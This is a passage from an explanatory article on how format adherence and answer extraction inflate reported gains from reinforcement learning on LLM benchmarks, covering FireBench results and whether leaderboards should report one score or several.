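| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor (box, then letters in the text) | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals (looks for a line beginning "Answer:") | −1.8 |

Even the 9.8 is probably too high, because that extractor missed answers from before training that the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found.

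The 82% figure is specific to this experiment. All four pairs come from one family of releases, and Lyu generated new replies with new prompts instead of reproducing the developers' published scores. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another method, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. That model already used the box when asked, so training had little room to improve its format adherence.

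Longer training can also improve the answers themselves. When Du and colleagues trained their small Qwen model for another 2,000 steps, its lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in the same test. Adherence rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. Since almost every reply was then in the right format, any large further gain in strict accuracy would have to come from better answers.

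A May 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had already raised the problem of unfairly low starting scores. Most of the seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers they examined reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when the untrained model was tested properly. They suggest that better formats, answer parsing, sampling settings and few-shot examples could produce similar gains without training. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) applies a similar split to self-correction, where a model revises its own answer, because a revision can raise the score just by making a right answer readable.

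Option scoring is a useful check on such gains because moving an answer into a box can't change the score. If option-scored accuracy rises after training, the model has become better at ranking the options. A model that has only learned to reason better in writing, however, may show no gain. Few developers seem to use this check. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 multiple-choice results in subjects outside the training. Developers had extracted 13 of them from written text and computed one from log-likelihoods. They didn't explain how they obtained the other three.

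Some improvements are not clearly matters of substance or format. In a pilot test with a different prompt, the untrained model gave no readable answer in 45.2% of its replies, compared with 24.2% for the trained model. When they answered, they were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7% respectively. The trained model's substantive accuracy was higher mainly because it settled on an answer more often. That helps a user, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned more about the tested subjects.

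### Tests of format alone

Dedicated tests cover many more formats than a benchmark that requires only one. IFEval, from 2023, uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions such as including certain keywords, writing in a given language or keeping to a certain length. FoFo, from 2024, tests complex formats from particular professional fields and uses a language model as the judge. FoFo found that a model's ability to follow formats was largely independent of the quality of its content.

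A more recent test is *FireBench* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, March 2026). They argue that older tests mostly reflect the needs of people who chat with a model, while businesses need output that other software can read. The format part of FireBench uses questions from reasoning and long-document benchmarks and requires answers in 21 formats, including JSON, XML and LaTeX boxes. It also includes programming problems in which the model must separate its reasoning, code and explanation. A program checks every reply.

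Some of the formats are slight variations on common ones. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, always followed the instruction to put its answer in `\boxed{}`, but used `\boxed[]` only 53% of the time when asked to. Qwen3 235B Instruct's adherence fell from 100% to 73% with the same change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models memorized familiar formats rather than learning to follow format instructions in general. The test is artificial, since few programs would expect square brackets, but the result fits the finding that training on boxed answers can make a model ignore a request for hash marks. High adherence in a familiar format is therefore weak evidence of adherence in an unfamiliar one.

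FireBench also has five other categories, such as sorting tables and declining to answer when unsure. The table shows six of the 11 models it tested, most of which newer versions have since replaced:

| Model | Format | Sorting tables | Overall, six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.3 | 92.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 62.2 | 93.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 70.5 |
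| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 39.9 | 76.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 65.6 | 38.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 63.3 | 16.0 | 58.6 |

DeepSeek came first overall but tenth out of 11 on format. In all three pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning model scored higher overall but lower on format. The overall score would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model if a developer needed reliable formatting.

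These tests complement the two-by-two table but can't replace it. They don't measure whether well-formatted replies to a developer's own questions are correct, and a failure on an unusual format may not matter to a product that uses a common one.

### One score or several

A leaderboard needs a single number to rank models, and software that searches for the best prompt needs one to maximize. Strict accuracy, the share of questions for which a program can read the model's answer and that answer is correct, suits both purposes. It has a clear meaning and gives no credit for a wrong answer in perfect format.

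An average of substantive accuracy and adherence is harder to defend. A model that answered "A" to every four-option question would score around 25% on accuracy and 100% on adherence, for an average of about 62.5%. The ranking also depends on the weights, which the data can't determine. With equal weights, Model B beats Model A by 83.5 to 75, but Model A ranks higher if accuracy counts for more than about 72% of the total.

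But strict accuracy doesn't show why a model failed. Model A's 56% could equally come from a model that always follows the format and gets 44% of its answers wrong. A better prompt or an enforced format might quickly fix Model A, while the other model would need more knowledge or better reasoning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues think following a format is an important ability in its own right but shouldn't distort measurements of knowledge, mathematics or reading comprehension.

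A leaderboard can rank models by strict accuracy and also publish the four counts for each model. Readers can then calculate the rate that suits their use, such as one that accounts for a repair step or penalizes wrong answers heavily.
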